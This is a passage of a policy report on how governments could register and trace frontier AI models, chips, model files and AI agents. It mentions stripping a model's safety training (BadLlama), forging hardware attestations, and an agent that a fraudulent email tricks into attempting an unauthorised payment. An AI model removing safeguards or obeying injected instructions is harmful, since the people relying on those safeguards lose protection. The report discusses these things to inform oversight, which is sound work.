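| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7% |

In DeepSeek's own tests, its model performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time, but by this estimate it was trained with only a third of the compute that would have required notifying the European Commission.

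The formula covers only the main training run. New York and California add any later fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower task. The EU also counts compute spent on producing artificial training data. Under the Commission's guidance, companies that modify someone else's model generally take on the developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Removing a model's safety training, as described in BadLlama, takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

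### Whether compute is a good guide

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and an outsider with access to the developer's computing records can check the total. The thresholds also spare small companies. But Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because they think it is too crude for deciding what safety measures a model needs.

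Sara Hooker, then head of a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. In one of her examples, shown in the table, Llama 3 8B did better on standard tests than Falcon 180B, released less than a year earlier, even though it was trained with about a fifth of the compute. Better data and training methods made up the difference.

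This kind of progress makes a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that rate holds, the compute needed will fall tenfold in about 27 months (3.3 halvings). Developers will then be able to use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today, and that model will fall well below New York's threshold.

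Distillation speeds this up. A developer can spend a great deal on one large model and then use its answers to train a small one cheaply. If the same developer trained both, the large model will at least have triggered the duty to report. If a rival distilled the model, possibly without permission, the rival's own total may stay far below the reporting threshold. New York's abandoned $5 million clause was meant to address this. Drone makers who kept their drones under 250 grams to avoid registration made them safer, but a distilled model may keep the ability that worried the regulator.

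Training compute also leaves out the compute used when a model runs. Since late 2024, leading developers have sold "reasoning" models that write out long chains of working before they answer. Writing 50,000 tokens of working takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as writing a 500-token answer, but it doesn't change the model's training total. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that developers could often cut training compute by a factor of ten by using ten to a hundred times more compute on each answer. That would be too expensive for a free chatbot but might be worth it for a few important tasks, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software.

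Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants, and each use has its own dangers. These uses share only technical properties such as compute and size, so a rule for the model as a whole can be based on little else. Wang, Selbst and colleagues would mostly regulate uses and their effects, which is what the EU's database of high-risk systems is for. Their argument is convincing for biased hiring but less convincing for help with a biological weapon, since the person using a model for that will not register the use.

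Hooker is right that compute thresholds miss many capable models, but most of her examples concern abilities that larger models already had. Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that the developers with the most compute will usually discover a new ability first, and that cheaper models catch up later. If so, a compute threshold would be fairly useful for warning officials that a dangerous ability is about to appear, but rather poor for keeping a complete list of who has it two years later.

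The number of models above the threshold will also grow. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10²⁶ (both 90% confidence intervals). Either total would be manageable compared with China's 1,245 filed services, but many of the models would be unremarkable by then. A fixed threshold would therefore cover ordinary models while missing a growing number of capable ones below it.

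The threshold could instead rise with the size of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of that size would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, with little change over time. But a developer could not be sure where the threshold was without knowing the size of its rivals' training runs, which they keep secret. The AI Act takes the simpler approach of letting the Commission change the number.

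### Testing abilities or listing companies

A law could instead define the models it covers by what they can do. Qiao and colleagues define frontier AI this way, with no fixed figure for compute or size. Their definition suits a report on risks, but a company lawyer could not use it to tell whether a particular model was covered. A usable rule would have to name an ability and a test, for instance whether the model gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon.

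Such a rule targets the danger itself and would cover a small distilled model. But test results come only after training and depend on how hard the testers try, and a developer testing its own model has a reason not to try very hard. Wang and colleagues add that there is no single task on which to measure a general-purpose model, and that common exam-style tests often bear little resemblance to real work. A model's score may therefore not show whether it can help someone in a laboratory.

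The EU combines the two approaches, using compute to start the process and abilities to resolve disputes. California and New York let companies set their own capability thresholds. Each large developer must publish a framework for deciding whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and can be fined for breaking it. Companies can therefore improve their tests without a new law, but they also have an incentive to promise little.

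*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) proposes regulating companies rather than models. The rules would apply to developers above a certain size, measured for example by their spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks come from how a company behaves, such as how well it guards its weights or what it lets unreleased models do on its own computers, and a list of models is a poor record of that behaviour. A company is also much easier to identify than a model, which may exist in fifty versions and change every few weeks. Bank regulators already do something similar when they supervise the largest banks more strictly, rather than particular loans.

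Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company threshold could miss a small company with a dangerous model, and that lawmakers might need other rules to catch it. New York's test uses revenue, which doesn't measure how much research a company does. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. A company like that could use far more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and still not be a large developer under the RAISE Act. It would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but it would not be on the register, and the attorney general's fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

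## Tracing chips, model files and running models

A developer that stays off a register still has to buy or rent chips, store its model in a file and, if it wants customers, run the model for them. At each of these points, officials could look for undeclared models or check that a declared model matches its register entry. Chips are the easiest to trace because they are physical objects with serial numbers, but finding a chip doesn't reveal what it is computing.

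### Why people compare chips with uranium

The chips that train frontier models can do thousands of calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. The chips are expensive. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists an alleged smuggling case in which about 5,600 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost $140 million, or about $25,000 each.

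Highly enriched uranium is also costly and comes from a few plants. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating computing power rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs need so much electricity that outsiders can detect them, governments can keep chips from particular buyers, and officials can measure computing power by counting arithmetic operations.

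It is even possible to work out a rough equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity". An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the kind of numbers used in training, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice. To reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a developer would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 32,000 chips

The figure is a less firm threshold than 8 kg of plutonium, because half as many chips could do the same job in twice the time. Chips are also reusable and, unlike uranium, can be used remotely from another country. For example, American rules generally allow a Chinese company to rent chips in Malaysia, subject to limits on the customer and the use.

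### Counting chips

A chip register would list each chip's serial number, owner and site, and owners would report every sale, as American companies do with strong radioactive sources. The United States has parts of such a system because it restricts exports of advanced chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces these rules, has records of what exporters shipped and to whom. BIS mostly lacks records of what each data centre has now. Only a group of pre-approved foreign data centres must keep inventories and report on them twice a year.

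With a good list, checking a site is much easier than measuring plutonium. Suppose 5% of the chips that should be in a large data centre are missing. An inspector who looks for 59 serial numbers chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

The sample can stay the same size however large the data centre is, but it must consist of real chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work. They also suggest asking owners to send back a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which would be hard to do if the chips were in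 another country.

Simple bookkeeping can turn up large gaps too. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Much of the missing plutonium at Tokai was dust stuck inside gloveboxes, but chips can't go missing that way. The other 50,000 or so could still be in a warehouse or at a site Nvidia did not count, and Epoch's estimate allows for the possibility that none went to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate in a written statement (2026) that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating.

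### How many chips smugglers have moved

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighed nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts this with his testimony on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power. Even the low end is about nine times the 32,000 chips needed for the training run above, although chips scattered among hundreds of buyers are not easy to use together.

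Epoch's figure blends two estimates. For the first, Epoch added up alleged cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations, failed deliveries and undiscovered cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell, and got about 700,000.

The least certain number in this calculation is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's middle guess is 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone. The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent, since Epoch modelled its dealer calculation on the CNAS one.

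Trade records provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap of over $3 billion needs an explanation, even though two countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

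### Finding a chip by the delay in its reply

A signal cannot travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 20 milliseconds after sending it a message, the chip is at most 3,000 km away. In practice it is much closer, because light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, cables take detours and equipment adds delays.

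Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer, in nearby Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it within two milliseconds, so the chip must be within 300 km of Singapore. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, would need at least about 13 milliseconds to answer.

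An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could mean either that the chip is in China or that its connection is bad. Landmarks need to be near where chips are supposed to be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

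Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be inside every circle. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this on a rented machine. The test accepted the true location and ruled out nine of 11 false ones. The landmarks' own locations must also be recorded accurately, since one of the 169 computers that replied seemed to answer faster than light because its registered location was wrong.

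Avellar and Grunewald note that the method reveals little about chips in transit or storage, because a chip that is switched off or in a crate cannot respond. Officials would need a rule for this, such as inspecting any site whose chips stop responding for a week. Otherwise a smuggler could avoid tracking by unplugging the chips, much as MH370 vanished from controllers' screens when its transponder stopped.

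The method also depends on knowing which chip answered. If an owner could copy the secret key out of a chip, another machine in Johor could reply while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. Nvidia did not design these keys to withstand expert attackers with physical access to the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. A program makes parts of a chip race one another to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish differs from chip to chip. Each test uses a new random setting so an owner can't replay an old answer.

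On 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs was right every time. But a register would need to tell millions of chips apart, and Tee and Happel don't yet know whether the pattern survives heat, transport or age. Another difficulty is that each run took about 2.9 seconds. An owner who found a way to finish it 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide more than 4,000 km of distance.

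### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress has been considering whether to make chip checks compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By 8 December it was not yet law, but the House had added it to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills restricting exports of chips and the machines that make them. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says Congress was on track to pass them within days.

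The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way to verify whether exported chips have gone somewhere forbidden. It does not require the use of signal delays. A draft that the House Rules Committee published in July 2025 also allowed regular audits, or certificates in which an American company states that it still controls the chips. The department could choose the least demanding of these, so the bill might lead to anything from live tracking to a yearly certificate.

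Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be a surprise. An owner who knows the date can bring chips back for the day. The criticism is fair, and officials could fix the problem when they write the detailed rules.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, has publicly called the required measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tracking by signal delay as highly feasible but imprecise, and gives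 a timeline of two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald think that about one year is enough.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a different objection, that adding a location feature to every chip would give hackers something new to attack. The risk depends on the design. A chip that only signs a random number exposes much less than one that accepts outside commands, and a remote off-switch would be a far more tempting target than either.

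Nvidia has meanwhile built its own software, which The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes as an optional update that would use signal delays to indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia now offers Fleet Intelligence, a free service that customers install themselves. Huang told senators it would help detect smuggling, but in its announcement Nvidia presents it mainly as a way for data-centre managers to watch for overheating and faults, and does not mention locating chips by signal delay. The check that a chip is genuine works on the two newest generations but not on the older Hopper chips, which Epoch thinks made up about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024.

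Smugglers will not install an optional program that reports on them. The program would be more useful if sellers required it by contract, because a chip that never reported would then stand out. Huang admitted at the hearing that some customers and countries might refuse (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### What reviews of the nuclear analogy conclude

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works on lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that the comparison was often useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. It also gives researchers a vocabulary and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

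Several of the works Hatz covers treat chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium. Critics reply that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and much of it is digital and hard to detect. Hatz accepts these differences and argues only that they don't make the comparison worthless. She is right, but this gives only modest support to anyone who wants to copy the IAEA.

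Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is one of the more hopeful works. Baker concluded that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as difficult as the nuclear checks governments have managed before, provided they prepare well in advance. The preparations include developing ways to inspect chips without exposing trade secrets.

Politics may be the larger obstacle. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear work. According to a study Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in America's lead. China could make much the same objection to a chip-tracking system that began as a way to enforce American export rules.

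Chips are harder to trace than nuclear material because they emit no radiation for a detector at a gate to pick up and leave no particles for an inspector to find months later. Officials can look for the heat and electricity use of an undeclared data centre, but Ansari notes that they can't tell AI training from a weather simulation by power use alone, and that nobody has published false-alarm rates for the method.

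Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy at sites where nobody was trying to hide it. But if one job in a hundred is AI training and the software misclassifies 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs, about five out of six alarms will be false.

An AI model's abilities are also harder to verify than a mass of plutonium, which is the same whoever weighs it. Counting an owner's chips shows the most training compute they could have used, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips had been used for.

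Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to link a chip in one register to a model in another. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots could have come from that run.

It needs hardware or firmware that nobody has yet made secure enough for the purpose. Ansari found that, of the 20 mechanisms he surveyed, those most useful for checking a treaty are the least developed. Counters built into chips to measure training compute, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. Ansari would settle for chips that reveal tampering, the standard IAEA seals aim for, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with.

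### Identifying a model file

A cryptographic hash can reliably identify an exact copy of a model's weights. It is a short code that a standard procedure calculates from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code whatever the file's size. In practice, two different files will never share a code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the weights. A developer could therefore put a secret model's hash on a public register without revealing the weights.

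A 64-character hash would identify the Llama 3.1 405B file, which is about 810 gigabytes. If an official found a copy on a seized computer, they could tell whether it matched Meta's original by comparing the two hashes.

But changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, and people who download models change them all the time. They fine-tune them, or compress them by rounding each number from 16 bits to four, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size while changing the model's behaviour only slightly. The compressed copy has the same or nearly the same dangerous abilities, but its hash no longer matches the one in the register.

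A digital signature shows who vouches for the file. The developer uses a secret key to sign the hash, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, with Google, Nvidia and others, released a common tool for signing models. Signing protects users such as banks from downloading a malicious imitation, but it doesn't reveal copies whose owners don't want to prove where they came from.

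Customers who use a model over the internet don't have the file, so they can't hash it. Hardware attestation is meant to let them check which model is running. The machine calculates hashes of the software it has loaded, which can include the model's weights, and signs the result with a key built into the chip. The customer, or an official, compares the result with the register. If the provider has loaded a different model, the hashes will not match.

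Attestation is the best available way to prove which model is running, as long as the provider cooperates and the keys stay secret. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000 extract the keys from its main processors and forge attestations. A smuggler who houses the servers might do this, though an honest company has little reason to.

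### Grouping models into families

McKernon and colleagues propose letting a developer register a whole family of models at once. When other people have altered a copy of a model, officials would need to work out which family it belongs to.

The easiest way to trace a modified model is to ask its publisher which model they started from. Publishers can state this on Hugging Face, and Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg used their statements in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) to draw family trees across 1.86 million models. They found that licence terms often became looser from one generation to the next, sometimes in breach of the original licence. The trees, and therefore this finding, cover only models whose publishers declared their sources.

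Comparing weights can also show whether models are related. Training starts from random weights, and fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so related models share patterns that would be very unlikely to appear in unrelated ones by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Sally Zhu and three colleagues at Stanford, used this to compare all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models. The test correctly identified every related pair, and it still worked after heavy fine-tuning. A second version could identify which parts of Llama 3.1 Meta had cut down to make a smaller model.

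This test requires both sets of weights, and the evidence is weaker when only the models' answers are available. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena used answers alone to look for derived models in collections totalling more than 600 models. They found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of the models they identified as derived were. That is accurate enough to decide whom to question, but a fine would need more proof, since up to one accusation in ten would be wrong.

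A model's outputs can sometimes reveal its origin. In 2024 a group of Stanford students released a model called Llama 3-V that could read ancient characters from bamboo strips kept at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A Chinese team had trained its own model on unpublished scans of those strips. The students' model made some of the same mistakes as the Chinese team's model. Two of the students apologised, and the group withdrew the model.

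Researchers call a distinctive trait of this kind a fingerprint. Developers can also plant one by training a model to give an odd answer to a secret question. A planted fingerprint can survive some fine-tuning, but only the developer can add it, and must do so before anyone copies the model.

None of these methods works reliably for a model distilled from another model's answers. Its weights start from their own random values, so comparing them with the other model's weights shows no relationship. Its answers may resemble the other model's, but resemblance alone is poor evidence because many models now learn partly from text that other models wrote.

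### Checking which model a service runs

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model. A customer who pays for Llama may get a compressed copy, which is cheaper to run, or another model entirely. If a register can be used to suspend models, a provider could evade a suspension by running the model under another name.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford examined the problem in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They sent the same prompts to a service and to a copy of the official weights that they ran themselves. A model usually answers differently each time, so one mismatch means little. They collected several answers per prompt and calculated how alike the two sets were:

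difference = average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the official answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, an answer from one set should resemble the other set as closely as it resembles its own, so the difference between the two similarities should be near zero. The test measured similarity mostly by counting how often two answers had the same character in the same position. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected a typical alteration 77% of the time.

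In the summer of 2024, researchers tested whether 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models gave the same answers as the official weights. Eleven did not. The test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so only one or two services would be expected to fail by chance if all 31 were running the official weights. But the test does not show whether a provider has cheated, compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its software.

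Later work showed how much answers can vary even when a service runs the model it claims to run. In 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model the same question 1,000 times, with randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. They differed because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch slightly changes the order of the arithmetic. Any test has to allow for this variation, so it can miss small alterations to a model.

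Will Cai and three colleagues at Berkeley found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that text-based tests need many questions and miss subtle changes, especially if a provider substitutes another model only some of the time. They recommended hardware attestation instead.

Tests work much better when the provider helps. In *DiFR* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues had the provider share the random seed, the number that determines the model's "random" choices. A checker with the same weights and seed can then predict almost every word. Given about 300 tokens (roughly a long paragraph) from a model compressed to four bits and the same amount from the original, the test would rank the compressed model's output as more suspicious more than 99.9% of the time. The checker needs a copy of the weights, so for a closed model it would have to be the developer or someone the developer trusts.

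When a provider won't reveal which model it is running, testers can compare the model's answers with those collected from known models. LLMmap, which Dario Pasquini and two colleagues presented in 2025, could tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight questions. A model missing from the collection is harder to identify because the tester has nothing to match it with.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), by Yage Zhang and colleagues, studied "shadow" services, which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the official version is expensive or unavailable. They found 17 such services used across 187 academic papers. In the three they tested in detail, nearly 46% of the identity checks failed. An error rate of about 5%, like LLMmap's, would explain only a small part of those failures. Three services are too few to describe the whole market, but researchers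 who used such services to study GPT-5 may have been studying a different model.

### Once the weights are public

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, their size gives some protection against theft. Copying 810 gigabytes at one gigabit per second takes almost two hours, and a company can watch for such a transfer or slow it down. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. This is much like watching the exits of a reprocessing plant. Counting what is left inside would be useless because, as with vials of anthrax, the count can stay the same after a theft.

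After a model file is published, nobody can find out how many copies exist, who has them or where they are. A hash identifies a copy that somebody has already found, but it doesn't help find copies on private computers. If someone fine-tunes a model at home and never shares the result, no register will list it and the original model's developer won't know it exists.

Tracking chips helps little here, because running a model takes far fewer of them than training it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes when each parameter is rounded to four bits. One server with eight H100s can hold it, since each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A system that reliably detected 32,000 missing chips could easily miss eight, and someone who had no chips could rent eight for an afternoon.

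Officials can still trace people who publicly release models or sell access to them. The original developer is known, anyone who posts a modified version on a website has an account there, and a company selling access has customers and a bank. The tests described above can link the company's service to a family of models. A criminal who runs a private copy to write scam messages or attack software leaves none of these leads. Investigators would have to start from the messages, payments and machines involved, as they would if a person had done the work, and they might never learn which model the criminal used.

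## Identifying AI agents

If an AI agent orders goods and never pays for them, the seller needs the name of somebody a court can order to pay. Finding out which model powered the agent doesn't help the seller much.

### Someone to sue

Hadfield's argument for registering agents starts with companies. An unpaid supplier can look up a company on a register and sue it by name. The online trading agent in Suleyman's example is not on any register, so it could order from a factory under any name, and the factory might never learn who had sent the agent.

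Hadfield describes two ways for governments to fix this. They could link every agent to a person or company responsible for the agent's actions, or register agents as legal persons that can make contracts and be sued in their own names.

The idea that non-humans can be legal persons is old. Slides from a workshop at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, trace it from Roman cities and a medieval pope to Salomon v Salomon, an 1897 English case. The House of Lords held that a bootmaker's company was a separate legal person from the bootmaker, although he owned all but six of its 20,007 shares. When the company failed, its ordinary creditors could not claim his personal money.

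The main objection to making agents legal persons is that an owner could set up an agent with very little money and walk away from its debts. A law could require each agent to hold a minimum sum or carry insurance. But an insurer would want to know who was running the agent before covering it, so somebody would still have to identify a responsible person.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a register of advanced robots. It also asked the Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make them responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected to this status in an open letter the following year, partly because manufacturers could use it to escape their own responsibility. The Commission did not take up the idea.

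Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a different case for it in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that AI systems with their own goals would have more reason to cooperate with people if they could own property and enforce contracts, because they would lose the benefits of trade in a conflict. The argument concerns future AI systems whose goals clash with ours, and it is of little use to a factory with an unpaid bill.

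The ITU slides call legal capacity for agents "impractical and at the very least premature", and favour making existing people and organisations clearly accountable. According to the slides, whoever trained the model, built the tool or bought it can currently blame somebody else. Holding one of them responsible seems the better choice for now. Anyone who wants an agent to have a separate legal existence can already run it through an ordinary company, which gives anyone the agent harms a defendant to sue without creating a new kind of legal person.

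### A number for each conversation

An owner's legal responsibility is of little use unless people can trace an agent's actions to its owner. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a way to do this by giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session with Anthropic's Claude 3. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to find out which system it belonged to, whether the system had any safety certificates, and whom to contact if it needed shutting down.

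Chan and colleagues compare identifying AI agents with identifying aircraft, where investigators need to know about both the individual Boeing 747 and other 747s. But an identifier for a chat session is more like a flight number than the registration mark painted on the aircraft, since it lasts only as long as the session.

A service with 100 million daily users would create at least 100 million instances a day. No government office could sensibly register them one by one, so the company running the service would have to issue the identifiers and keep the records. An investigator would take the identifier to that company, as American police take a gun's serial number to its maker.

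Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile for agents that can have a large effect on the world, for instance by spending money or contacting people. They also expect some businesses to want agents to have identifiers. A shop that had lost money to faulty agents could refuse orders from any agent without one. This would put pressure on honest companies to give their agents identifiers, but a criminal could run an agent privately and make it pose as a human shopper.

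Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, has proposed tiered registration, with different requirements for different agents. Tiers make sense because agents vary widely in the damage they can do. An agent that tidies a calendar hardly needs a register entry, while one that can sign contracts for a company probably does. Tiers could be based on the authority an owner has given an agent or on the abilities of the model behind it, but authority is much easier to check. Estonia's scheme is also based on authority, although it has no tiers.

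### An address and not a lock

Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code. The first digit shows the person's sex and century of birth, the next six give the date of birth, the next three distinguish people born on the same day, and the last is a check digit that helps detect typing errors. Anyone who knows a friend's date of birth can therefore work out most of the friend's code.

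This does no harm, because Estonians don't treat the code as a secret. Luukas Ilves, formerly the Estonian government's chief information officer, explains in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that it appears on invoices and class lists, and that knowing someone's code gets you nothing. He calls it "an address, not a lock". To log in or sign as another person, a thief would need that person's ID card or phone app and its passcodes. Many American organisations, by contrast, have treated knowledge of a Social Security number as evidence of identity, which is why a stolen one is valuable.

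Estonia's state registers, banks, pharmacies and schools file their records under the same code. Estonians make more than 100 million legally binding digital signatures a year, or over 70 per resident.

For agents, the most important part is how Estonians authorize others to act for them. An accountant who files a company's tax return logs in under her own identity, with rights the company has granted her, so the tax system can distinguish her from the owner. Ilves counts more than 190 separate permissions that he can grant for tax and customs reporting alone. Each one records who gave the authority, who received it, what it covers and how long it lasts.

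Software can already do much of an accountant's work, but these records don't list it. If a business owner lets an agent use the owner's login, the tax office sees only the owner. The login also lets the agent do everything the owner can, including things nobody meant it to do.

### What Estonia announced

On 17 June 2026, Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal from his AI advisory board to give AI agents official codes. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) says an owner should be able to set an agent's spending limit or restrict it to viewing data, preparing a document or drawing up a payment. The aim is to make clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible.

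Estonia's announcement does not mention legal personhood for AI agents, and Ilves writes that the country does not now aim to give them any new rights. The authority belongs to the owner, who lends part of it to an agent and can take it back. Bloomberg's headline, "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers", was wrong, as was a former Estonian minister's claim that the country was preparing to create the world's first official non-human member of society.

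The government helped cause the confusion by announcing "digital identities for AI agents". By October the economy and industry minister, Liina Vahtras, was explaining that the codes would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own.

Ilves describes the design under discussion as a linked machine identity, stressing that this is his own view and not government policy. A person would request a second code in the same format as their existing one. It would probably begin with 9, which no living person's code does, so anyone could tell the two apart. A separate register would hold the code and link it to its owner.

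The code would belong to a single machine identity held by the owner, who would let different programs act through it. Taavi Kotka, another former government technology chief, points out that a person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day, so registering each one would be unworkable.

Suppose a woman in Tartu wants an agent to pay her electricity bill. She registers a machine code for it and tells her bank that the code may view her bills and pay the electricity company up to €150 a month for a year. When the agent logs in, the bank checks that the code is valid, looks up what it may do and makes a €90 payment. The bank's records show that her agent made the payment, rather than the woman in person.

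In March, a fraudulent email tricks the account holder's agent into trying to pay €900 to a stranger. The bank refuses because the payment exceeds the agent's spending limit, and she withdraws the agent's permission while she finds out what happened. The agent's identifying code makes it possible to give it a different limit from hers.

If she had been running three programs through the same code, the bank's records would not show which one was fooled. She would have to check the programs' own records, if any exist. The scheme traces actions to a person well, but it is not designed to trace them to a model or developer.

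### One code each, and eleven pages of objections

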